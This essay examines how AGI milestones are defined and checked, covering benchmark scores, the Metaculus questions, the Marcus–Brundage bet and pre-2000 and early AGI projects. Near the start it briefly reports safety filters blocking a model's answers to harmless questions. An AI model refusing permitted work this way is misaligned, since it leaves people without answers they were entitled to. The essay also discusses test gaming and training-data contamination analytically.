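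The scores depended on the model's reasoning effort and on how the researchers counted refusals. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all sixteen right in 35.3% of families at low reasoning effort and in 67.6% at its highest setting, so a milestone without a limit on time or cost could have either result. Counting refusals as failures lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4% to 63.0%, because the provider's safety filters blocked some of its answers to harmless questions.

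### Passing without the ability

If the robot makes coffee in all 29 homes under the rules in the table, outsiders know that it can make coffee. Whether the test also measures general intelligence is a question of construct validity. Outsiders could look for evidence by giving the robot related jobs, such as making tea or finding the fuse box. If it fails at these, its success with coffee came from something narrower than general intelligence.

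Kelly and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that questions measure the same thing in models as in people. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the types models answered least accurately. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The four questions in each family don't seem to test a single ability either. A model that couldn't count objects should fail most of the questions in a counting family, but among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on just one question.

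*Gaming* a test means passing it without using the ability it was meant to detect. Rohrer imagines a company that measures its concern for employees by the number of reported injuries. The simplest way to get a perfect score is for nobody to do any work. People who discuss the coffee test have already ruled out robots with a built-in coffee maker.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data without anyone meaning to cheat. If the answers are there too, the model can get every question right without having the ability being tested. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. This protects the test, but outsiders have to trust the people who hold the questions, and Google wrote the questions, graded the answers with one of its own models and ranked its own models on the list. The researchers had a model from Anthropic check the answers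 marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly right. OpenAI's models also took the first two places. Still, Rohrer had warned years earlier that researchers may be tempted to favor benchmarks on which their own systems do well, which supports Burnell and colleagues' call for an independent auditor.

A milestone can be perfectly checkable and still have almost nothing to do with its apparent subject. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been achieved*, forecasters had to predict whether an official government source would make such a declaration by July 31, 2026. Anyone could check the answer in the news, but a government could declare AGI for prestige without having it, or have it without announcing it.

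### The Metaculus questions

The forecasting site Metaculus hosts two questions about the arrival of general AI, and thousands of people have read their dates as forecasts of AGI. The easier one concerns "weakly general" AI. To count, one unified software system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could supposedly do with ease:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
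- Solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to see what a pronoun refers to.
- Score at the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after a limited amount of play.

These conditions specify range, prior knowledge and pass marks far better than the word "AGI" does, but some have become harder to check since they were written. Loebner's contest is over, so someone has to judge whether a system would have won it. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders usually can't inspect its training data to confirm this.

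By February 2026, Ethan Mollick considered three of Metaculus's four conditions met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and Metaculus requires one system to meet all four conditions. A newer model may well meet those three, though someone would have to test it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest condition because it is the only one with an opponent, but by Mollick's count it was met before the Atari game.

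The single-system requirement was meant to exclude bundles of narrow programs. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous* describes a way around it by fine-tuning one language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same network would then handle all three and could talk about its work, but this would tell us little about how it would do on any other task.

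Metaculus opened a stricter question in August 2020. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* contains a copy from March 2026. The Turing test now lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to identify the machine. Given suitable robot hardware, the system must build a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects and solve, on its first answer, programming problems like those used in job interviews. The tasks no longer have to be easy for a graduate, as long as "at least some humans" can do each one.

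Metaculus must have rewritten some of these conditions after forecasting began, because the exam questions appeared in September 2020 and the Ferrari kit dates from about 2021. A revision can fix a bad condition, but early and late forecasters may then have answered different questions under the same title.

The Turing test and the Ferrari task each require only one success. By the same calculation as for the ten homes, one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, so it is weak evidence that the system can pass the Turing test "reliably", as required. The way success is judged is also a weakness. A copy of the question on a prediction market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists three ways to settle it, one of which is a credible statement by the system's developers. A company could in principle settle the question by announcing that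 its system meets the conditions, as long as Metaculus believed it.

Both questions were still open when Metaculus listed them in the second half of 2026. The median forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the stricter version. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had shown a median of April 2030 in early 2025, which moved to September 2032 by March 2026. It isn't clear how many of the roughly 1,900 forecasters considered specific conditions, such as the model car task, and how many responded only to the title. The conditions make it possible to score a forecast, but a newspaper that reports "AGI by 2030" on this basis turns a forecast about four assorted tasks into a much broader claim.

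### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Brundage cared only about the money, he would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to accept those odds.

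| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new movie, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about new novels that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
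| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify |

An AI system that could do everything in the first two rows would have six points and lose. To win, it must do eight of the ten tasks, including at least two from the last row. No single person could do eight. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight would be strong evidence of generality, which seems right. A score of six or seven would be very little evidence about whether AGI had arrived. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

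The terms deal with several of the eight points at the start of this section. Different systems can do different tasks, and some tailoring is allowed, but the tasks shouldn't require ten completely separate systems. The suggested limit for each task is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Both sides have to agree on the judges, who have "broad discretion" and may take months. The judges can count a task that no system has done if they decide that one could have done it within the limits. This keeps Brundage from losing just because nobody tried a task, but it also means that an outsider may have no demonstration to check.

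Marcus and Brundage's mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, so a single failure anywhere in the literature could have meant failing the task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected, they settled on 20 papers from different areas and required a perfect score. The proofs may rely only on definitions and theorems that are already in formal libraries or can be added with little extra reading. A perfect score would show, with 95% confidence, that a system's success rate is above 86%, but a system that gets 95% of papers right would have only a 36% chance of passing. These exact conditions make the task far easier to judge, but they exclude papers that rely on large amounts of mathematics nobody has formalized.

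"Pulitzer-caliber" can't be fixed in a similar way. The judges could submit the book to a real competition, but most good books don't win prizes, so losing wouldn't show that the book fell short.

The bet is still open. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. AI has advanced a lot since then, especially in mathematics, where Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. Since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the judges may have to decide whether a theorem can count as a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. They may also have to decide how much human involvement is too much.

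The list came up again in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definition, and pointed to the ten tasks. Forrester, a research firm, objected that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. That is a good reason not to treat a score below eight as proof that AGI is absent, but Huang's claim still lacks a definition. Forrester preferred its own criteria from August 2025, which were learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and judged that Astra just met their first stage. Publishing criteria 13 months early is better than choosing them after the result. But Forrester judged the result itself, and its account gives no number of trials or pass mark for any of the three criteria.

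Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, complains in Planned Obsolescence that people read phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in very different ways. Cotra instead proposes a milestone based on consequences, a population of AI systems that could keep running and copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The systems would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz and make chips. Few readers would think this milestone has already been met. But nobody can run the test, so observers would have to judge from how much of the work still depends on people, and Cotra expects a period in which they can't tell whether the systems have reached the milestone.

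## Why did AI projects before 2000 miss the general intelligence they promised?

Few researchers before 2000 set terms as detailed as those of the Marcus–Brundage bet. In the five projects below, some people announced aims too vague to check, while others announced aims that anyone could check but had little reason to expect success on time.

| Project | Stated goal | Money | Intermediate goals | Outcome |
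|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth summer project, proposed 1955 | A "significant advance" on language, abstraction, problem solving or self-improvement in machines | $13,500 requested, $7,500 granted | None | Discussions, and one substantial program that two visitors brought with them |
| Simon and Newell's forecasts (1957) and General Problem Solver | Four achievements within ten years; one program for many kinds of problem | US Air Force funds, through the RAND Corporation, for the program | None for the forecasts | Computer chess champion almost 30 years late; a program that solved formal problems and puzzles |
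| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | Computers that converse, translate and reason from stored knowledge | About $400 million | Three stages, with a target for computing speed | Fast experimental machines that few people used |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | A self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a planner for naval battles | About $1 billion | A schedule of demonstrations | Partial demonstrations and some useful tools |
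| Cyc, from 1984 | Enough common sense in a computer for it to learn the rest by reading | About $200 million over four decades | Numbers of rules written | Millions of hand-written statements and some commercial uses |

### A summer at Dartmouth

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and three colleagues asked for ten people and two months to make a significant advance toward machine intelligence. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They didn't say how large an advance had to be to count as significant, or who would decide.

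The Dartmouth organizers listed seven topics but no steps. On language, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out any examples. On the grid of targets and plans, the project had a vague target and hardly any plan, which is no great fault in a summer of discussion. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation was unsure whether money would be available for such a visionary project. The foundation gave a little over half the amount they requested.

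According to KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, many participants came for only part of the summer, and the only substantial program shown was Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist. McCarthy could have called it the significant advance he had predicted, and nobody could have proved him wrong, even though Newell and Simon had designed it elsewhere before the summer began.

### Four forecasts and a General Problem Solver

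The Logic Theorist searched for proofs by transforming logical formulas step by step, using rules of thumb called *heuristics* to choose which transformation to try. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) reports that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

Encouraged by this, Simon gave a banquet speech in November 1957 that he had written with Newell, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four forecasts for the next ten years:

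1. A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it.
2. A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of such programs.

Of Simon's forecasts, only the one about chess can be checked without a judgment call. For the theorem and music forecasts, someone has to decide which theorems are important and which critics count. In the same speech, Simon said that a computer in Illinois was composing music and that a competent judge had told him it was aesthetically interesting, so a lenient judge could have counted the music forecast as already met when he made it. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts only the chess forecast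 as having come true, in the 1990s. Another judge might add the theorem forecast, because in 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years.

Simon based his ten-year forecast on existing programs and on how fast the field was moving. He also warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and the best chess programs he could cite knew only the rudiments of the game. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw then wrote their own chess program. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) says it never played remarkably well. The three men had no series of results from which to estimate how quickly chess programs were improving.

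Some people saw this at the time. A chess expert quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* read the articles on the team's program and laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, wrote a sarcastic *Letter to the Editor* advising anyone who wanted to be honored as a prophet never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell replied with a *Letter to the Editor* that summarized Bellman's charges against them as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and set out to answer all three.

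The chess forecast therefore had a checkable target but an unrealistic plan. Simon never accepted that it had failed. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, he called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. A sponsor who had planned around 1967 could not agree with him, though someone who cares mainly about the direction of progress could.

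Newell and Simon meant their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to be general. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes how it works. GPS compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an action that reduces it. If something blocks the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces, but the car's battery is dead, so getting a new battery becomes the new goal.

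This works in principle for any problem, but someone first has to give GPS a description of the problem's objects and actions, and of which actions reduce which differences. That description can contain most of the intelligence needed to solve the problem.

The method also fails on some very simple problems. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* gives the Sussman anomaly as an example, which uses three toy blocks. Block C sits on A, and B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that works on one difference at a time may move C to the table and put A on B, but then it has to take A off again to move B. If it starts by putting B on C, A is at the bottom of the pile. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, but the program has to consider both parts of the goal together to find it.

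The General Problem Solver (GPS) was better specified as a psychological theory than as a route to general intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that a program can serve as a theory of behavior because it predicts which problems a person will solve and roughly how long each will take. Experimenters could compare those predictions with how real people performed. The goal of general intelligence was vague because nobody had said which problems a "general" solver had to solve. But Newell and Simon had published how GPS worked, so critics could find the three-block problem it couldn't solve.

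### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's reply

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion on its growing number of AI grant applications. He spent two months reading and writing to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divided the field into three parts. Lighthill found respectable progress in automating specific tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He thought the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots", had largely failed, and a general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

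Lighthill's main explanation was the *combinatorial explosion*. If a program has ten options at each step, it must consider 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead and 10 billion to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Lighthill found that programs succeeded when their programmers had built in much human knowledge about one subject, as with DENDRAL, which worked out chemical structures from laboratory data. Programs without such knowledge did well only on tiny problems.

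Lighthill was wrong about some particulars, such as machine recognition of handwriting, which he thought was completely out of reach. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks. But he was right about generality. He reported a common view that nobody would build a highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the 20th century, and this dated prediction came true. His report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

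In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out the field's main scientific aim, which is to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. A chess player, for example, has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill had praised an automatic aircraft landing system that used conventional engineering. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals and a runway guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

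McCarthy also denied that the combinatorial explosion had taken anyone by surprise, since researchers had invented heuristics to deal with it. But he conceded that GPS was one of the general schemes that had led their inventors to publish mistaken predictions, and he wished such people would express their hopes more cautiously. He also complained of what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and writes a paper about it without explaining how the program works.

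McCarthy's defense shows that basic AI research had a subject of its own, but it is less useful to a funder trying to judge progress. When Lighthill complained that chess programs had reached only the level of a good amateur, McCarthy said he couldn't see how to set a date by which they must do better. He had, however, bet £250 that they would do better by 1978, and he lost.

### McDermott's complaint about names

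In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized his colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", names that assume what a researcher has yet to show. A programmer who calls the main part of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understands.

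McDermott thought the name "General Problem Solver" (GPS) had caused a lot of needless excitement, and he proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. Far fewer people would have expected a program with that name to become a general intelligence. He also mocked researchers who find the faults in the first version of a program and then act as if they had already written the second. Ireson-Paine, a programmer, notes that this discourages others from doing the work, because it appears to be done.

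Larkfield's "brain-inspired architecture" of memory, perception and reasoning, from the invented announcement earlier, would fail McDermott's renaming test. But that test can't show whether a program understands English, because renaming it G0034 leaves its abilities unchanged. Finding out requires testing it on sentences its author didn't choose. Mitchell points out that people now give benchmarks wishful names too. High scores on a "reading comprehension" benchmark led to headlines that computers read better than humans, when the machines had only done well on that set of questions.

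### The large programs of the 1980s

By the 1980s many researchers had accepted Lighthill's finding that programs need knowledge. Companies were buying *expert systems*, programs built from rules supplied by specialists, and governments hoped to go much further.

Japan's planners wanted parallel computers that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, when existing machines could perform about 100,000 at most. They also wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. By 1992 the machines had reached the low end of the speed target, but the project had not produced the translation system. The speed target was testable and the plan for reaching it was realistic. The weak part of the plan was the assumption that speed would lead to intelligence, because a machine that draws conclusions faster still needs the right facts and rules to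 start from.

DARPA's program, the American response, had the clearest targets of the five, since anyone could see whether its autonomous vehicle stayed on the road. But DARPA's planners expected the vehicle to need much better computer vision and an expert system roughly a hundred times faster than existing ones, and they scheduled these advances before anyone knew how to make them. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometer at walking pace, but shadows and changes in sunlight caused problems. Two years later it crossed a few hundred meters of rough ground at about 3 kilometers an hour, and DARPA dropped it as a demonstration before the end of the decade. In 1984 McDermott had imagined that autonomous vehicles would fail and funding for the whole field would collapse within five years as a result. Mitchell notes that an "AI winter" of reduced money and interest did begin about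 five years later.

Mitchell blames brittleness for the trouble with expert systems and with the methods used in both government programs. The software broke down in situations its programmers hadn't foreseen, because human experts rely on common sense that they never think to write down. Douglas Lenat started Cyc to supply that common sense. His standard example was a medical program that would diagnose measles in a rusty car, since no doctor thinks to write a rule that cars don't catch diseases.

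Lenat's staff wrote such rules by hand. In 1986 he estimated the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, and he expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading. Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of statements, but it never learned to read well enough to take over the work from the staff. The rule count measured how much they had written but not how close Cyc was to learning without them. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions but could not ask the system most of them.

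Cyc's target of "common sense" was vague, but Lenat's claim about reading was specific enough to be shown to be wrong. He had no good evidence that 250,000 rules would be enough or that learning would speed up once the system had them.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

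In 1973 McCarthy expected that a master-level chess program would need more than better search. He thought it would have to recognize patterns that correspond to "chess ideas" and break a position into smaller problems. Lighthill, who was not an AI researcher, described the chess programs of his day as combining human knowledge, built into the scoring formula, with the computer's speed in looking ahead. That is also a fair description of Deep Blue, though Lighthill found the results of his day discouraging and didn't foresee how far the same approach would go.

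Deep Blue's engineers could measure whether they were on course, which Simon and Newell could not do in 1957. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had his program Belle play against versions of itself that looked different distances ahead. Each extra *ply*, meaning one move by one player, added roughly 200 rating points, enough to win about three-quarters of the points in a match. With good pruning, looking one ply deeper takes about six times as much computing. If computer speed doubled every 18 to 24 months, programs would gain a ply every four or five years from faster hardware alone. The gains shrank at greater depths, but engineers could still measure them.

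Deep Blue had a checkable target and a realistic plan, but the resulting system was not generally intelligent. Its special chips generated chess moves and its formula scored chess positions, neither of which would help it write a letter or even play checkers. Mitchell cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus on the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any improvement in a program is progress along a single path toward full intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

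### Which explanations fit the record?

Lighthill's explanation, that methods which worked on toy problems did not scale up, fits GPS well but expert systems less well. Developers could add more rules to an expert system, but it kept meeting situations that no rule covered. Chess is a partial exception because search did scale up there, from rudimentary play to the world championship, but the range of things a program could do did not grow.

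Sponsors also encouraged large promises. Lighthill remarked that scientists with military or similar funding tend to avoid disagreeing in public, hoping to keep the total budget high. This helps explain how Strategic Computing could grow to a billion dollars on a schedule that depended on unproven advances. It explains much less about the 1950s, when the Rockefeller Foundation hesitated to fund Dartmouth and gave it very little, and Simon made his forecasts in a speech and didn't need them to win a grant.

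More of the projects fell short because researchers had no theory of how hard the problem was. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote in 1955 that the major obstacle was writing good programs and that machine capacity mattered less. Yet Laird and Rosenbloom recount that Newell's first chess design stalled for lack of computer memory, and that his team had to abandon its favorite programming language because it wouldn't fit on machines that held 4,000 words. People also misjudged which tasks would be hard. Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, later explained that "easy things are hard". People see and walk without noticing how they do it, so they underestimate what a machine needs to do the same. Algebra and chess feel difficult but turned out to be easier to program. A researcher who ranks tasks by how hard they feel will take success at chess as a sign that the other tasks are nearly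 solved.

Still, nobody has such a theory today either, so its absence doesn't excuse every confident prediction of a date. Simon, DARPA's planners and Lenat could all have said they didn't know how long the work would take.

Defenders of these projects can point to much useful science. The programming languages that Newell's team wrote for the Logic Theorist introduced lists, recursion and other techniques that programmers still use. McCarthy credited AI research with the language LISP and early proposals for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. While working on chess, Newell, Shaw and Simon noticed that the game has only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves, an observation that led twenty years later to the parallel hardware in HiTech, a strong chess machine. *Allen Newell* (National Academy of Sciences, 2024) describes how Newell spent most of his later career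 trying to overcome the limits that had kept his early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. DARPA's support for AI planning also led to DART, a scheduling tool for military transport in the Gulf War, which agency officials said repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

By-products such as DART and LISP are good evidence that the money wasn't wasted. They don't show that the predictions of general intelligence were right, because DART is a program for planning cargo transport and LISP is a programming language. McCarthy wrote that AI's practical contributions had so far been "mostly peripheral" to its central problems. A funder willing to pay for such by-products can support open-ended research without a date for general intelligence, as Britain's council could have done in 1973.

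## What did the first self-described AGI projects leave unspecified?

By 2000 most AI researchers had stopped promising general intelligence. The few who still pursued it adopted the name AGI over the next decade, and many of them knew one another. Peter Voss, a software entrepreneur, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, wrote chapters for the book Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. Shane Legg co-wrote a section of Voss's chapter. Goertzel advised the Singularity Institute but disagreed with it publicly in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

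| Project | Promise | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novamente, later OpenCog | A virtual toddler, then human-level AGI | Toddler three to eight years after full funding; human-level AGI by 2019–2021 | Software that controlled game characters, among other uses; still active in 2020 |
| Singularity Institute | A "seed AI" that improves itself and stays safe | By 2008, only once the theory was ready | No seed AI; the institute turned to safety research |
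| Adaptive A.I., later AGi3 and Aigo | A system that can learn anything | The "foreseeable future" | A commercial chatbot |

### Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel had been refining one design since about 1996. He first tried it at the company Webmind, which had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001, then at Novamente and in the open-source project OpenCog. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) described Novamente as a hybrid. In its lower part, activity spreads through a network, so recognizing one thing makes related things easier to recognize. Its upper part represents logical, causal and spatial relations explicitly. Voss and Legg objected that people had written much of the upper part by hand, so its symbols might have no connection to anything the system had sensed. They could make such a specific objection because Goertzel had published his ideas.

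His forecasts were harder to assess. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", where "singularity" means a point at which machine intelligence improves itself beyond human ability. At a conference in 2009 he said that seven years were left, according to The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter noted the caveat that it was ten years only "if we really tried". The forecast date was still 2016, which is odd given the caveat. If the ten years start when people really try, there should still have been ten years left after three years of scarce funding.

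In 2010 Goertzel estimated that a serious attempt at AGI would take 33 people five years, at about $5 million a year in the United States or as little as $10 million in total elsewhere. He thought they could build an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character with roughly a small child's abilities, in that time, though he allowed that it might take three years or eight. A roadmap on OpenCog's website from around that time put full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021.

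This was an improvement, because a donor could have met the condition and waited for the result, but the toddler was still loosely defined. Goertzel's latest book ended by describing how the system would respond when someone told it to build something surprising out of blocks. A program that picked at random from 500 stored designs might surprise a visitor on the first day. In his estimate, Goertzel didn't specify who would judge the toddler, how many requests it had to handle, or what result would count as failure. Even if the toddler was late, he expected dramatic progress within three to five years, enough to persuade funders to continue, but this gave them no way to tell when to stop.

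Goertzel was confident because he thought existing computer science made every part of the design very likely to work roughly as expected, and that the whole should then reach human level. He acknowledged that several of the parts still posed research problems big enough for a doctoral thesis. If a design has ten such parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 35%. Even if they all worked, the whole might not reach human level.

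One of OpenCog's developers was more cautious than the roadmap. He argued that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough, and thought it was unlikely to take more than 20 years with adequate funding. That deadline hasn't passed yet, and "adequate" is almost as vague a condition as "really tried".

The large investment never came. Goertzel estimated in 2010 that the team had implemented about 40% of the design, mostly the parts that Novamente's commercial projects needed. He warned that 40% of a brain doesn't have 40% of its abilities. In an interview, Dambrot (2011) described him applying OpenCog to characters in virtual worlds. The roadmap's dates for human-level AGI passed without it being achieved. A later profile, *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, reports his view that people could have had AGI by now if they had tried. Because nobody ran the project he priced,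 nobody can prove him wrong, and the missed dates are only weak evidence against his design. His continued confidence is also untested, so it isn't evidence for the design.

### Voss's company

According to Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, Voss listed his first software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, sold it, and spent ten years studying intelligence. In 2001 he founded Adaptive A.I. to build a system with what he called "the ability to learn anything".

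Voss planned to start with roughly the abilities of an animal and leave language, logic and abstract thought for later. He believed that these were elaborations of the same basic pattern processing and would need no new foundations. He cited evidence that higher animals and people differ little in their genes and that the gap between them opened quickly in evolutionary terms. He admitted that this belief was controversial, but the whole plan depends on it. If abstract thought needs something that animals lack, a company could complete every early stage without getting closer to the last one.

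His paper does contain intermediate tests. One system would have to do three jobs in simulated two-dimensional worlds:

- As a security monitor, it learns what a building normally looks like by watching it, recognizes minor disturbances from examples, and treats anything else as serious.
- As a sight assistant, it moves an "eye" on spoken command and names at least a hundred objects, including new ones that a trainer teaches it.
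- As a maze explorer, it learns which objects help or harm it and finds hidden rewards.

Voss conceded that other programs had done all of these many times. He wanted one system to do them without task-specific programming. That is a sensible test of generality, but outsiders would have to read the code to check that it contained no routine written for mazes, and Voss kept some of the algorithms secret. He set no error rates or dates for the three tests. He said nobody had agreed on measures of low-level general intelligence, and he expected his team to develop better ones as it went along.

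The company finished its first engine in 2008. In Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, Voss said that once the company started selling products, the business helped to validate his approach but "our AGI research was essentially halted". In 2002 he had warned that commercial considerations sometimes divert AGI projects. Around the start of 2014 he formed a new company, AGi3, which raised $4 million and began a 30-month project to build another prototype. On an Intel podcast, the host introduced him as still working toward AGI while selling a chatbot to companies such as 1-800-Flowers. The chatbot business is respectable but far from his original path, on which he had called language "a costly sideshow" at that stage.

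### Yudkowsky's criticism

Yudkowsky (2008) complained in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that nearly everyone in the field was rushing to write code instead of first looking for a theory precise enough "to permit stable self-improvement". He also complained that nobody had to pass any test before starting an AGI project.

He made these points alongside judgments about people. He said the second point struck him over lunch at a conference, when the head of a funded AGI project at a large corporation turned out to be a creationist. He also rated the people at AGI conferences as above-average scientists who fell short of leading figures such as John McCarthy and Google's Peter Norvig. He based this rating on conversations and on how people wrote, and it can't be checked. Both points could be true however able the attendees were.

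The complaint that AGI research had no entry test was accurate, though most other research has none either. The lack of a test matters more for AGI because a chemist with a bad theory usually gets a bad result within months, while an AGI researcher with one could keep adding parts for decades. An outsider therefore couldn't infer anything about a plan from the fact that someone was working on it, or even that a corporation was funding it.

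The complaint about theory is stronger for a system that rewrites itself than for AI in general, since a mistake in such a system's goals could carry over into every later version. The commenter James Miller replied that AGI would probably come from small, continuous improvements in services such as Google search, which needed no precise theory of self-improvement. His guess has held up better than most from that time. Large companies built the leading systems of 2026 by improving one model after another, but they still lack reliable methods for making such systems safe, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

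Goertzel answered in the comments that there are many kinds of intelligence and that Yudkowsky might be recognizing only his own kind. He argued that since nobody knew how to build AGI, nobody could say which kind the work would need. He also saw no reason why a creationist couldn't solve the engineering problems. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky dismissed eminent researchers who thought human-level AI was far off, saying they couldn't know, yet trusted himself to tell after a short chat who couldn't build it. Yudkowsky replied that judging a person is much easier than predicting a date.

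The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the AGI researchers who were writing code. At twelve he had tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, and got stuck on the subroutine for understanding the question. He thought the day's work had still taught him something, and that AGI researchers might succeed at something other than their stated goal. Yudkowsky answered that people can also learn something by taking apart an alarm clock. Aaronson's point is a good defense of tinkering, but it doesn't support promises of AGI by a certain year.

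### The Singularity Institute's own plan

The Singularity Institute had its own project to build AGI, starting from a *seed AI*. This first system would be written by people and be good enough at programming to improve its own design. Each version would be better at making the next, so people would have to build only the seed. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described a mind as many specialized processes that depend on one another, organized in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. These levels can guide a design, but they don't by themselves specify what the first working version should be able to do, or how anyone would know that the seed was good enough to start improving itself.

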